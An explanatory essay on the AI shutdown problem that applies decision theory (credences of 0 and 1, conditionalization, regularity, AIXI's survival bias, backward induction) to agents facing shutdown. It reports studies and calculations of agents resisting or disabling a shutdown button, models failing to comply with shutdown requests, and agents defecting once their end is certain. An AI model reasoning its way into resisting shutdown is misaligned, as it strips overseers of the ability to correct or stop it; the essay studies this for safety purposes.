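# How shutdown-aware agents should behave when they become certain about shutdown

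## The shutdown problem and what being certain means

The shutdown problem is the AI safety problem of designing an artificial agent that meets three conditions (Thornley, 2024). The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third condition matters as much as the other two, because if engineers could build only agents that stop on command and do little else, developers might still choose to build useful agents that do not stop. Philosophers and decision theorists work on the problem alongside computer scientists because it depends on what an agent believes and prefers.

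The shutdown problem comes from *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), a workshop paper written mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation. They used a shutdown button as a small formal model of a larger question, which is how to build an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They did not expect real machines to have a literal button. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. They listed five requirements for the agent's goals, which should give it (1) a reason to shut down after a press, (2) no reason to prevent a press, (3) no reason to cause one, (4) a reason to build other machines only if those machines also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise a reason to pursue its ordinary task. Thornley's conditions keep all of these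 except the fourth.

The obvious danger is that an agent will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, since it can usually achieve more of almost any goal while it is running. A less obvious danger, which Soares and colleagues point out, is that an agent whose goals put too high a value on being off might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the rule against causing shutdown from this setup, arguing that an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also argues that the usual case for the problem's difficulty needs substantial further assumptions before it can support fears of an existential catastrophe. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested current models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded tasks. Seven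 models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of the requests, depending on the type of task, although they could check that each request was genuine. These figures describe what models do after a request arrives, so decision theory is still needed to work out what an agent should do beforehand, given its beliefs about whether a request will arrive.

### Credences, lotteries and the ratio formula

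An agent's credence in a proposition is the probability it assigns to that proposition. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are never negative, and they add up to 1 across a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case. An agent is certain of a proposition when its credence in it is exactly 1, so its credence in the proposition being false must be exactly 0. An agent with a credence of 0.999999 is very confident but not certain.

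The standard advice for an agent choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here, an ordinary maximizer is an agent that picks the act with the highest expected utility and has no special attitude to shutdown. References to an agent's beliefs and preferences can be read as shorthand, since Thornley asks only that the agent act as it would if it had them.

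Thornley divides time into discrete timesteps and calls a full sequence of situations and actions a trajectory, which is roughly one possible life of the agent. Trajectory-length is the number of timesteps the agent runs before shutdown. An agent that makes five paperclips, then four, and shuts down at the third timestep has a trajectory of length 2. A trajectory in which the shutdown signal never arrives counts as having its own length. An act rarely guarantees a single trajectory, so each act comes with a lottery, a probability distribution over trajectories. These probabilities are the agent's own credences and may be badly wrong, so an agent can be certain of something false.

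The support of a lottery is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. Suppose an act gives the agent a 0.6 chance of a life of length 1 and a 0.4 chance of a life of length 2. Both lengths are in the support. If the chances move to 0.999 and 0.001, the support stays the same. If they move to 1 and 0, length 2 is no longer in the support. This is the formal difference between high confidence and certainty. It matters because some designs treat a pair of lotteries differently depending on whether their supports match.

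The last piece of machinery is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. The usual formula is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that someone will press the button today, and a credence of 0.15 that someone will press it and the agent's work will survive. Its credence that the work survives, given a press, is then 0.15 / 0.2, or 0.75. If the agent is instead certain that nobody will press the button, P(B) is 0. The probability that someone presses it and the work survives cannot be higher than P(B), so it is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0. This is undefined, not zero, because the result of a division multiplied by the denominator must equal the numerator, and every number multiplied by 0 equals 0, so no answer fits better than any other.

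Textbook statements of the formula therefore require that P(B) be greater than 0. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek counts this as a defect, since conditional probabilities may be well defined even where the condition has probability zero. For example, the probability of a press given a press should surely be 1, but when a press has probability zero, the formula gives 0/0 for that too.

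The gap affects designs for shutdown. One utility function that Soares and colleagues examine includes a correction computed from the agent's expected utility given that the shutdown button is pressed and its expected utility given that it is not. If the agent is certain either way, one of those conditions has probability zero, so the correction is undefined. They do not discuss this case, but the result follows directly from their definition.

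### Four certainties about shutdown

"The agent is certain about shutdown" can mean at least four things, and they call for different behaviour.

An agent may be certain that shutdown will come at a given time. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a road through traffic or wait for a gap. The robot is certain that shutdown will come at timestep 5 in either case. If it crosses at once, it is equally likely to get four good timesteps or to lie broken for all four, so its expected utility is 2. If it waits, it loses the first timestep but gets three good ones, for a utility of 3, so it waits. Shutdown plays no part in the decision because both options are certain to give the same trajectory-length. An agent may instead be certain only that shutdown will come eventually. It then gives credence 0 to running forever but may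 spread its credence over many possible dates.

An agent may instead be certain that shutdown will never come. It then assigns credence 1 to trajectories in which the shutdown signal never arrives, and 0 to every other trajectory-length. Such an agent cannot work out how things would go if the signal came, because the conditional probabilities it would need are 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent can be certain that no act can change the chance of shutdown without being certain whether shutdown will happen. It might have a credence of 0.3 that the button will be pressed tomorrow and be certain that nothing it does will change that figure. People who believe that the date of their death is fixed but hidden from them hold a similar view. The two kinds of certainty are easy to confuse because the robot at the roadside has both: it is certain when shutdown will happen and that it cannot influence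 it.

Finally, shutdown may be certain under one act and uncertain under another. One act might guarantee shutdown after a single timestep, while another leaves a 0.4 chance of a second timestep. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a 2025 paper that uses the same three conditions as Thornley, describes a more extreme case, in which blocking shutdown sets a shutdown variable to 0 and causing it sets the variable to 1, so either act makes the outcome certain.

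This last kind of certainty can be mistaken for the others. Suppose an agent is certain that shutdown will come at noon because it is certain it will leave the button alone. It may still believe that resisting would work. That belief shows up in the separate lotteries for leaving the button alone and for resisting, but not in the agent's overall credence of 1 in shutdown at noon. Soares and colleagues and Thornley both give every act its own probabilities, which keeps the two beliefs separate.

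Thornley's First Theorem covers only some of these certainties. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, given some seemingly modest conditions on its preferences. The agent's credence in a press is *f* if it tries to prevent one, *g* if it leaves the button alone and *h* if it tries to cause one, with 0 ≤ *f* < *g* < *h* ≤ 1. The agent can be certain that its interference would succeed, since *f* can be 0 and *h* can be 1. But *g* must be strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is certain the button will be pressed, or certain it won't be, if left alone.

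All four certainties are states of belief, and an agent can behave as if it had one of them without having it. Soares and colleagues show that an agent with the correction described above acts "as if it believes that it will observe Press with probability 0", even though its actual credence in a press might be a half. The agents that Thornley proposes behave as though they were certain that they could not affect when they are shut down. They can believe, accurately, that they can affect the timing, but they do not care about it. Thornley regards this as an advantage over planting a false belief, which would be hard to instil reliably. The agent might also later see through the false belief, or try to reconcile it with the rest of its knowledge by revising true beliefs. An agent that merely behaves as if a press were impossible can still have a positive credence in one, in which case the ratio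 formula applies as usual.

### When resistance pays

To see what certainty changes, suppose that an ordinary maximizer would lose 1,000 units of future value if it were shut down. It can resist in advance, say by disabling the button, which always works but loses 1 unit. Let *p* be its credence that shutdown will come if it does nothing. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000 × *p*, and resisting loses exactly 1, so the agent resists if *p* is greater than 0.001. In general, the threshold is the loss from resisting divided by the loss from shutdown.

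| Credence in shutdown if the agent does nothing | Expected loss from doing nothing | Expected loss from resisting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Does not resist |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 | Does not resist |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | Resists |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | Resists |
| 1, and resistance cannot work | 1,000 | 1,001 | Does not resist |

The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect low thresholds in practice. An agent has to care about the future to be of much use, and the more it cares, the more it would lose by being shut down. Thornley's example is a fact-finding agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next timestep than 50 at this one. On mild assumptions, such an agent will give up the 50 facts if it must do so to avoid shutdown and discover the 101.

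An agent with credence 0 in shutdown does not resist, and neither does an agent with credence 0.0005, so an observer could not tell them apart from this choice alone. If the value at stake rises to 10,000, the threshold for resisting falls to 0.0001, and the agent at 0.0005 resists. The agent at 0 still does not, and it never will for any finite stake, as long as resisting has some downside. This is why an agent that is certain it will never be shut down is attractive to a designer.

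The drawback appears when the agent plans what to do after a press. If the agent can instead wait and resist only once the button is pressed, still successfully and still at a loss of 1 unit, a plan to comply has an expected loss of 1,000 × *p* and a plan to resist has an expected loss of 1 × *p*. The plan to resist is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even one in a billion. At *p* = 0 both expected losses are 0, so expected utility gives the agent no reason to prefer either plan. If someone does press the button, the ratio formula cannot supply the new credences the agent would need to reconsider.

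At credence 1, the agent's decision depends on whether resistance can work. If it can, the agent gives up 1 unit to save 1,000, and no agent in the table has more to gain. If it cannot, resisting adds 1 unit to a loss that will happen anyway. With these stakes, resisting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of shutdown by more than 0.001 compared with doing nothing. An agent that is certain it cannot change the chance therefore stays passive, whether its credence in shutdown is 1 or 0.3. An agent that is only highly confident that resistance would fail may still resist. If it is sure of shutdown when it does nothing but has a credence of 0.002 that resistance would work, resisting has an expected gain of 2 units and uses up 1, so the agent resists.

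Soares and colleagues' first theorem rests on a similar comparison, except that their agent loses something by resisting only if the button stays unpressed. The agent is better off resisting when the added chance of the button staying unpressed, multiplied by the value at stake, is greater than the loss multiplied by the chance that the button would have stayed unpressed anyway. If the agent is certain that the button will be pressed unless it resists, that last chance is 0 and the loss no longer affects the comparison. The agent is then better off with any resistance that has some chance of success, provided that it values what it can still achieve afterwards more than shutting down. If the agent is instead certain that the button won't be pressed, the theorem does not apply, because it assumes an act that makes a press less likely and the chance of a press is already 0.

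An agent that can become certain about shutdown raises two questions. The first is how it should behave when its credence in shutdown is 0 or 1, especially if it receives a shutdown order to which it had assigned probability 0. The second is whether its designers should let it become certain at all. A credence of 0 removes its motive to disable the shutdown button in advance, but also leaves it without guidance if someone presses the button.

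## How an agent becomes certain, and whether it can change its mind

An agent that wrongly gave shutdown a credence of 0 would be less of a worry if ordinary evidence could correct it. Under the standard rule for learning, ordinary evidence can't. The rule is conditionalization: on learning E, an agent replaces its credence P(A) in each proposition A with P(A given E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks this into two steps. The agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility that E rules out, and then multiplies the credences that remain by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. Neither step can raise a zero. The proof takes two lines, for any A with P(A) = 0 and any evidence with P(E) > 0:

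P(A and E) ≤ P(A) = 0, because two things together are never more probable than one of them alone.

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

The same proof applies to all later evidence, so a credence of 0 is permanent. A credence of 1 is also permanent, because the credence in the proposition's negation is then 0.

Suppose an agent is certain that nobody will shut it down today, but gives a credence of 0.001 to receiving a shutdown notice, which it would take to be a drill or a prank. When a notice arrives, the agent becomes certain that it is a drill or a prank. A second notice leaves it just as certain that nobody will shut it down. Now suppose another agent starts with a credence of one in a million in a real shutdown, and each notice is 1,000 times as likely if the shutdown is real. Its credence rises to about 0.001 after one notice, 0.5 after two and 0.999 after three.

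The proof works only if P(E) is above zero. An agent that had assigned the notice itself zero probability could not use the ratio formula. It would need another rule, such as a Popper function, which takes conditional probability as basic.

### How a credence reaches zero

The simplest way for an agent to become certain that it won't be shut down is for its designer to leave shutdown out of its model. For example, a delivery robot's model of its day might cover weather, traffic and battery failure, but not someone pressing the shutdown button. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek distinguishes giving a possibility a probability of zero from giving it no probability. In a running program the two usually have the same effect, because a missing outcome, like one with probability zero, adds nothing to a sum over outcomes.

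An agent that has never considered shutdown can be easier to correct than one that has considered it and given it zero credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule, developed by Wenmackers and Romeijn, for agents that think of a new possibility. Suppose a robot's credences in rain and sun are in the ratio 1:2, and it then thinks of a button press for the first time. The rule keeps the ratio of rain to sun the same and adds a number for the press, giving 1:2:*x*. It does not fix *x*, so the robot can start taking shutdown seriously. A robot that had already considered a press and given it zero has the ratio 1:2:0, and under the same rule it keeps that ratio, so its credence in a press stays at zero.

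Evidence can also lead an agent to a credence of 0, because conditionalizing on E gives E a credence of 1 and its negation a credence of 0. Suppose an agent reads an entry in a maintenance log that an engineer has disconnected the button. If it conditionalizes on "an engineer has disconnected the button", it gives a credence of 0 to every possibility in which the button works, and no later log entry to which it gave a positive probability can raise that credence. If it instead conditionalizes on "the log contains this entry", it is certain only about the log and can still suspect a mistake. Many zero credences that come from evidence are harmless. For example, an agent that is running at timestep 5 has every reason to give a credence of 0 to having shut down for good at timestep 3.

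The third cause is that computers store most numbers with limited precision. In the common 64-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2^−1074, or about 4.9 × 10^−324, and anything half that size or smaller rounds to 0. If a credence starts at 1/2 and each day's evidence halves it, the stored value becomes exactly 0 after 1,074 days, or after 24 days in the 16-bit half-precision format.

The problem can also come sooner in the 64-bit format, if the program stores the agent's credence that it will keep running and works out its credence in shutdown by subtracting from 1. The format has no room for numbers between 1 − 2^−53 and 1, so the stored value rounds to 1 on day 53, when the credence in shutdown should still be about 5.6 × 10^−17. Nothing in the agent's evidence justified certainty in any of these cases, but the zero is as permanent as any other, since multiplying 0 by a later update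 gives 0. (Programmers who store the logarithms of probabilities mostly avoid this.)

### What long survival does

One might expect an agent that has run for years without interruption to become certain that it will never be shut down. A standard way to model this is the rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that the agent faces the same unknown chance of shutdown each day, that the days are independent, and that the agent begins by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* days without a shutdown, its credence in a shutdown on the next day is

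1 / (*n* + 2).

To see why, let *θ* be the daily chance of shutdown. The probability of surviving *n* days is (1 − *θ*)^*n*, so after *n* days the agent's beliefs about *θ* have the density (*n* + 1)(1 − *θ*)^*n*, with mean 1/(*n* + 2). A similar calculation gives a credence of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that a shutdown will happen within the next *m* days.

| Days survived | Credence in shutdown the next day | Credence in shutdown within the next 1,000 days |
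|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.908 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

After 1,000 uneventful days, the agent's credence in a shutdown tomorrow is about 0.001, but its credence in a shutdown within the next 1,000 days is still about 0.5. The credence for the next day keeps falling but never reaches zero, so a believable warning can still raise it.

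In this model, though, the agent is certain from its first day that it will eventually be shut down, and no amount of survival can change that. It spreads its credence evenly over a continuous range of values for *θ*, the daily chance of shutdown, which leaves a credence of 0 for the single value *θ* = 0. Its credence in a shutdown within *m* days therefore approaches 1 as *m* grows.

A small change to the agent's starting credences removes this certainty. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.1 that shutdown is impossible and divides the other 0.9 as before, that 0.1 rises to about 0.991 after 1,000 days. With further survival it would approach 1, but it would reach 1 only through rounding.

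### An agent that learns it will live forever

Survival is also biased evidence, because an agent can only observe that it has survived. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes how this bias affects AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally general learning agent. AIXI gives some positive weight to every environment in a very broad class of programs and updates the weights by conditionalization as it acts and observes. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to prove things about learning agents in general.

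AIXI's model uses semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities can add up to less than 1. It needs them because some programs never produce another output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If an environment gives a 0.6 chance to one next observation and a 0.39 chance to the only other possible one, the missing 0.01 is the chance that no observation comes. This counts as death because an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions.

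Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Whether the agent avoids or seeks death then depends on how its designers scale the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as a better one is available. If the rewards are all negative, it seeks such an action out. They mention the shutdown problem and tentatively suggest that designers could use the second kind of agent as a tripwire that destroys itself on becoming too capable.

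AIXI's beliefs depend on the relative weight it gives to the true, risky environment and a safe copy of it. In the safe copy, the probabilities of the possible observations have the same proportions but are scaled up to total 1. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, the safe copy has assigned a slightly higher probability to what AIXI observed, so its weight rises relative to the true environment's. If the risk of death is 0.01 at each step, every step AIXI survives multiplies the ratio of the risky environment's weight to the safe copy's by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, the ratio is about 0.00004 of its original value. AIXI can't learn from the only evidence that would favour the risky environment, because that evidence is its own death.

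Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero as it survives more steps, whatever the true risk. The estimate never reaches zero, because surviving doesn't prove there was no risk, but it can be far too low. If 100,000 agents each faced a 0.01 chance of shutdown every day, about four would still be running after 1,000 days. Using Laplace's rule, each of the four would estimate the next day's risk at about 0.001, a tenth of the true value.

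In their words, AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", so it can still believe that some actions might kill it. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and the safe and risky environments predict the same observations for an agent that never jumps. Its relative credence in them therefore never changes, and it goes on believing that a jump might be fatal. In the same way, an agent that has never disobeyed its operators could become nearly certain that they won't shut it down while still expecting them to do so if it disobeyed.

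How far this applies to a real shutdown depends on what else the agent can observe. In this model, no one observes a death. An agent with access to news, maintenance schedules or the records of other agents could learn, without being shut down itself, that operators shut systems down, and that evidence would help counteract the bias.

### The case for regularity

If zeros are permanent, an obvious precaution is never to assign one. Philosophers use the term "regularity" for the requirement that every possibility get a credence above zero. Whether this requirement is reasonable depends on what counts as a possibility. Hájek points out that "Clinton is the number 17" is logically consistent, yet an agent can reasonably give it zero credence. The version of regularity he takes most seriously applies to live possibilities, roughly those the agent isn't certain are false.

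One argument for regularity appeals to open-mindedness. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wrote that an agent that broke the requirement and learned by conditionalization "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Brian Skyrms argued along the same lines. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, sets out the premises in detail, and in outline they are:

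1. An agent that learns by conditionalization never raises a credence from zero.
2. For any live possibility, there is some evidence that ought to make a reasonable agent confident of it.
3. A reasonable agent that learns by conditionalization therefore gives no live possibility a credence of zero.

Easwaran rejects the first premise as stated because it holds only for evidence that had a positive probability. If the agent can learn something to which it gave probability zero, a broader account of conditional probability can let that evidence raise other probabilities from zero. If the agent can't learn such a thing, Easwaran doesn't consider it stubborn for never believing it. The second point doesn't help much with shutdown, since an agent can receive a shutdown notice. The first point is sound, but it helps only if the agent's designers have given it the broader account, because an agent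 with only the ratio formula is as stubborn as Lewis feared.

The other main argument is about betting. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony published versions of it in 1955, and Robert Stalnaker in 1970. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0 that anyone will shut it down today. Someone offers it a contract under which it pays $1,000 if it is shut down and receives nothing if it isn't. On the usual view, the fair price of a bet is the credence multiplied by the stake, which here is $0, so the agent should regard the contract as fair. But if shutdown is a live possibility, the agent might lose by signing and cannot gain. A reasonable agent wouldn't call that fair, so it wouldn't have a credence of 0 in a live possibility.

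Easwaran answers that an agent need not treat every bet with an expected value of exactly zero as fair. It can use the possibility of a loss as a tie-breaker and refuse. That deals with the free contract, but if the other party also pays the agent one cent, the expected value is positive and the agent signs, whatever the stake. Easwaran says a similar example, in which the penalty is torture, proves too much, because an agent that was merely very confident would sign as well. That is true only if the stake is small enough. An agent with a credence of one in a billion signs when the stake is $1,000 but refuses once it passes $10 million. The agent with a credence of zero never refuses, so to save a cent's worth of storage, it would delete the only instructions for handing over its work.

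### Objections, and a finite list of shutdown times

Most objections to regularity begin with very large sets of possibilities. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can each have a probability of at least 1/100, and so on. So only countably many, meaning no more than could be placed in a numbered list, can have a positive probability. The points on a dartboard and the instants in an hour are too numerous for any such list. If an agent expects a shutdown in the next hour and treats all instants alike, it must give each exact instant a credence of zero, even though one of them will be the moment of shutdown.

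Lewis answered by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but smaller than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. Mathematicians have had a rigorous theory of such numbers since the 1960s. Timothy Williamson objects that they fail even for a fair coin tossed once a second forever. If *p* is the probability that every toss lands heads, then a second fair coin, first tossed one second later, should also have probability *p* of always landing heads, since starting late makes no difference. The first coin should have the same probability of always landing heads from its second toss on, since those tosses happen at the same moments as the second coin's. But for the first coin to land heads every time, its first toss must land heads as well, which halves the probability. So *p* is half of *p*, which means it must be zero rather than infinitesimal.

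Colin Howson and others have disputed whether the sequences are alike. In *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, Parker defends Williamson and argues that Howson's objection is about how set theory represents the tosses.

Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, states a theorem that raises a more general problem. Whatever fixed range of values we allow for probabilities, even one that includes infinitesimals, some possibilities must get probability zero if there are enough of them. Hájek compares the debate to an arms race that the opponents of regularity can always win.

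Easwaran objects instead that infinitesimal credences describe more structure than any physical agent's beliefs could have. An agent's credences presumably depend on physical facts, which ordinary real numbers describe. But proving in standard set theory that any function takes real numbers to infinitesimal ones requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist but gives no way to construct them. Ordinary accounts of how a mind depends on matter don't need that axiom.

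None of these difficulties arises for an agent that chooses among a finite list of shutdown times. Suppose the list contains each of the next 365 days and "later or never". The agent can give each of the 366 entries a credence of 1/366, or any other positive credences that add up to 1, without using infinitesimals. An endless list of days causes no trouble either if the agent gives 1/2 to the first day, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, but it cannot treat all the days as equally likely.

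Exact instants needn't worry a designer much either, because a digital clock counts in ticks, and the agent can give every tick in the next hour a positive credence. Pruss (2021) makes a related point in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, arguing that infinite coin tosses and continuous spinners do not actually come up in science. For the cases that do, he argues, ordinary probabilities can preserve "enough" regularity.

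Some objections to regularity apply even to a finite list. Easwaran's replies to the arguments for regularity don't depend on infinity, so they still count against the claim that rationality requires it. Hájek also cites several philosophers who hold that an agent deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to its own choices, though he grants that this is controversial. If they are right, an agent that could press its own shutdown button may have no credence in shutdown while it deliberates, however short the list. Regularity over a list also doesn't cover possibilities the list omits, which is a reason to include a catch-all entry such as "shutdown by some means not considered here".

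For a designer, though, whether an agent can be regular matters more than whether rationality requires it. An agent can be regular over a finite list of possibilities. Regularity would also affect Thornley's lotteries, because if every act gave every trajectory-length a nonzero probability, any two lotteries would have the same support.

### Learning without becoming certain

Starting with positive credences is not enough if the agent then conditionalizes on evidence that it treats as infallible, since doing so creates new zeros. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more flexible rule for experiences that make a proposition more or less likely without settling it. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a gambler who looks at a cloudy sky and becomes more confident, but not certain, that a racecourse will be muddy. If the experience moves the agent's credence in E to some new value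 *e*, Jeffrey conditioning sets its credence in any other proposition A to

*e* × P(A given E) + (1 − *e*) × P(A given not-E).

When *e* is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization. For example, an agent might start with a credence of 0.5 that the button is disconnected, and give a shutdown today a probability of 0.01 if it is disconnected and 0.2 if it is connected. Its credence in a shutdown is then 0.105. If a blurred camera image raises its credence that the button is disconnected to 0.95, its credence in a shutdown falls to 0.0195. If a sharper image later lowers the 0.95 to 0.3, its credence in a shutdown rises to 0.143. Had the agent conditionalized on "the button is disconnected" after the first image, its credence in a shutdown would have fallen to 0.01, and it would have remained certain that the button was disconnected even after the second image.

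Jeffrey conditioning cannot raise a credence that is already 0. If P(A) is 0 and P(E) is strictly between 0 and 1, then both conditional probabilities in the formula are 0, and so is the result. If P(E) is 0, then P(A given E) is undefined under the ratio formula, and Easwaran notes that Jeffrey's rule is then undefined too. The rule protects an agent from overconfident readings of its evidence, but it doesn't help an agent whose designers left out the possibility of shutdown or whose hardware rounded the probability of shutdown to 0.

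An agent can escape a false certainty if it can lower a credence of 1. Philosophers have studied such revisions mostly through cases of unreliable memory. In one case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by sea, they will give her a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who comes by the mountains is certain of her route while she is on it. On arrival she has the memory she would have had either way, so her credence that she came by the mountains should drop from 1 to 0.5, which conditionalization forbids.

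Michael Titelbaum's amended rule allows an agent to give up a certainty. Credence ratios stay fixed only between possibilities that fit the agent's certainties both before and after the change, so the agent can return to the ratios it had before it became certain. The rule does not specify when an agent should give up a certainty.

The agent that trusted the maintenance log could recover in this way. If it stopped treating "an engineer has disconnected the button" as certain, it would return to the credences it had before reading the log, when it still thought the button might work. An agent that began with a credence of zero in shutdown has no such earlier state to return to.

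## When the agent is certain that shutdown is coming

An ordinary maximizer that is certain of shutdown has a reason to resist only if it thinks resistance might work. If operators have scheduled a shutdown for 5 p.m., the maximizer may try to talk them out of it, but not if it is certain the shutdown will happen whatever it does.

When shutdown is unavoidable, resistance is not a safety concern. But an agent that is certain it will be shut down loses every reason for good behaviour that depended on having a future.

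### What a certain end takes away

Long-term investment is the simplest example. Suppose a warehouse robot can spend an hour tidying a storeroom, which loses 6 units of work but saves 1 unit in every later hour that the robot runs. If it is certain it will shut down 4 hours after it finishes tidying, it would lose 6 units to save 4, so it doesn't tidy. If it thought it was equally likely to have 4 or 20 hours left, the expected saving would be 12 units, so it would tidy. The same reasoning applies to testing, maintenance and keeping records.

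Tidying the storeroom can still be worthwhile for a robot that is certain it will be shut down, if its goal includes the work that other robots will do there afterward. If its goal covers only its own output, nothing after the shutdown matters to it.

Punishment and reputation also influence an agent through future consequences. Operators can threaten to retrain a misbehaving agent or take away its permissions, and other agents can refuse to deal with one that has cheated them. None of this deters an agent that is certain it will be shut down before the consequences arrive, unless it cares about them for some other reason.

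### A game with a last round

Game theorists study this effect with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

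Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and that after every round there is a chance *δ* of another. A player that always cooperates expects

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*).

A player that defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to

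*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 |

At *δ* = 0.9, both players are certain that the game will end eventually and expect it to last ten rounds, but they still cooperate. So an agent's certainty that it will eventually shut down does not prevent cooperation here.

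Cooperation breaks down when both players know exactly when the game will end. Suppose they know it has ten rounds. In round 10 they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect. In round 9 they can foresee that they will both defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves each player with 10 points instead of the 30 they could have had by cooperating throughout. It also applies if the players know only the latest date the game could end.

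### How a little doubt restores cooperation

People do not usually play this way. In experiments, they often cooperate for a while even though the game has a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why. In its main model, both players know the number of rounds, but one of them, Column, assigns a small probability *q* to the other, Row, being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

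A self-interested Row has a reason to keep this doubt alive. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is self-interested, and backward induction makes both defect for the rest of the game. With *n* rounds left in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, departing can earn Row at most 4 points more than mutual defection throughout would. The bounds that Kreps and colleagues prove imply that carrying on earns Row at least 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 8 points more than mutual defection. Row therefore carries on whenever

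*n* > 2 + 6 / *q*.

If *q* is 0.1, Row plays tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues also show that neither player defects until roughly that point, provided that no other equilibrium would be better for both players than the one they are in. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they therefore cooperate for at least the first 937. If *q* is 0.01, they are guaranteed to cooperate for only the first 397. These bounds are cautious, and in one example Kreps and colleagues expect defection only in the last round.

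The doubt can even be about what the other player knows. Suppose Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, but Row is not sure that Column knows this. Row still plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column plays along because pretending to be deceived is profitable. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model on people and found that it seemed to predict their behaviour well.

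Reputation can keep a self-interested agent cooperative for most of its run, even if everyone knows when the run will end. This result from Kreps and colleagues, who were not writing about shutdown, is only partly reassuring for a designer, because a self-interested agent still defects in the last round, however good its reputation is.

### Language models in a known last round

Language models differ widely in how they handle a known last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played games that included this prisoner's dilemma, with prompts that gave the total number of rounds. In ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started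 at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may instead just not apply backward induction. Their cooperation may also have declined in response to defection rather than because the last round was near. The frontier models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. Affonso ran each of these pairings only once.

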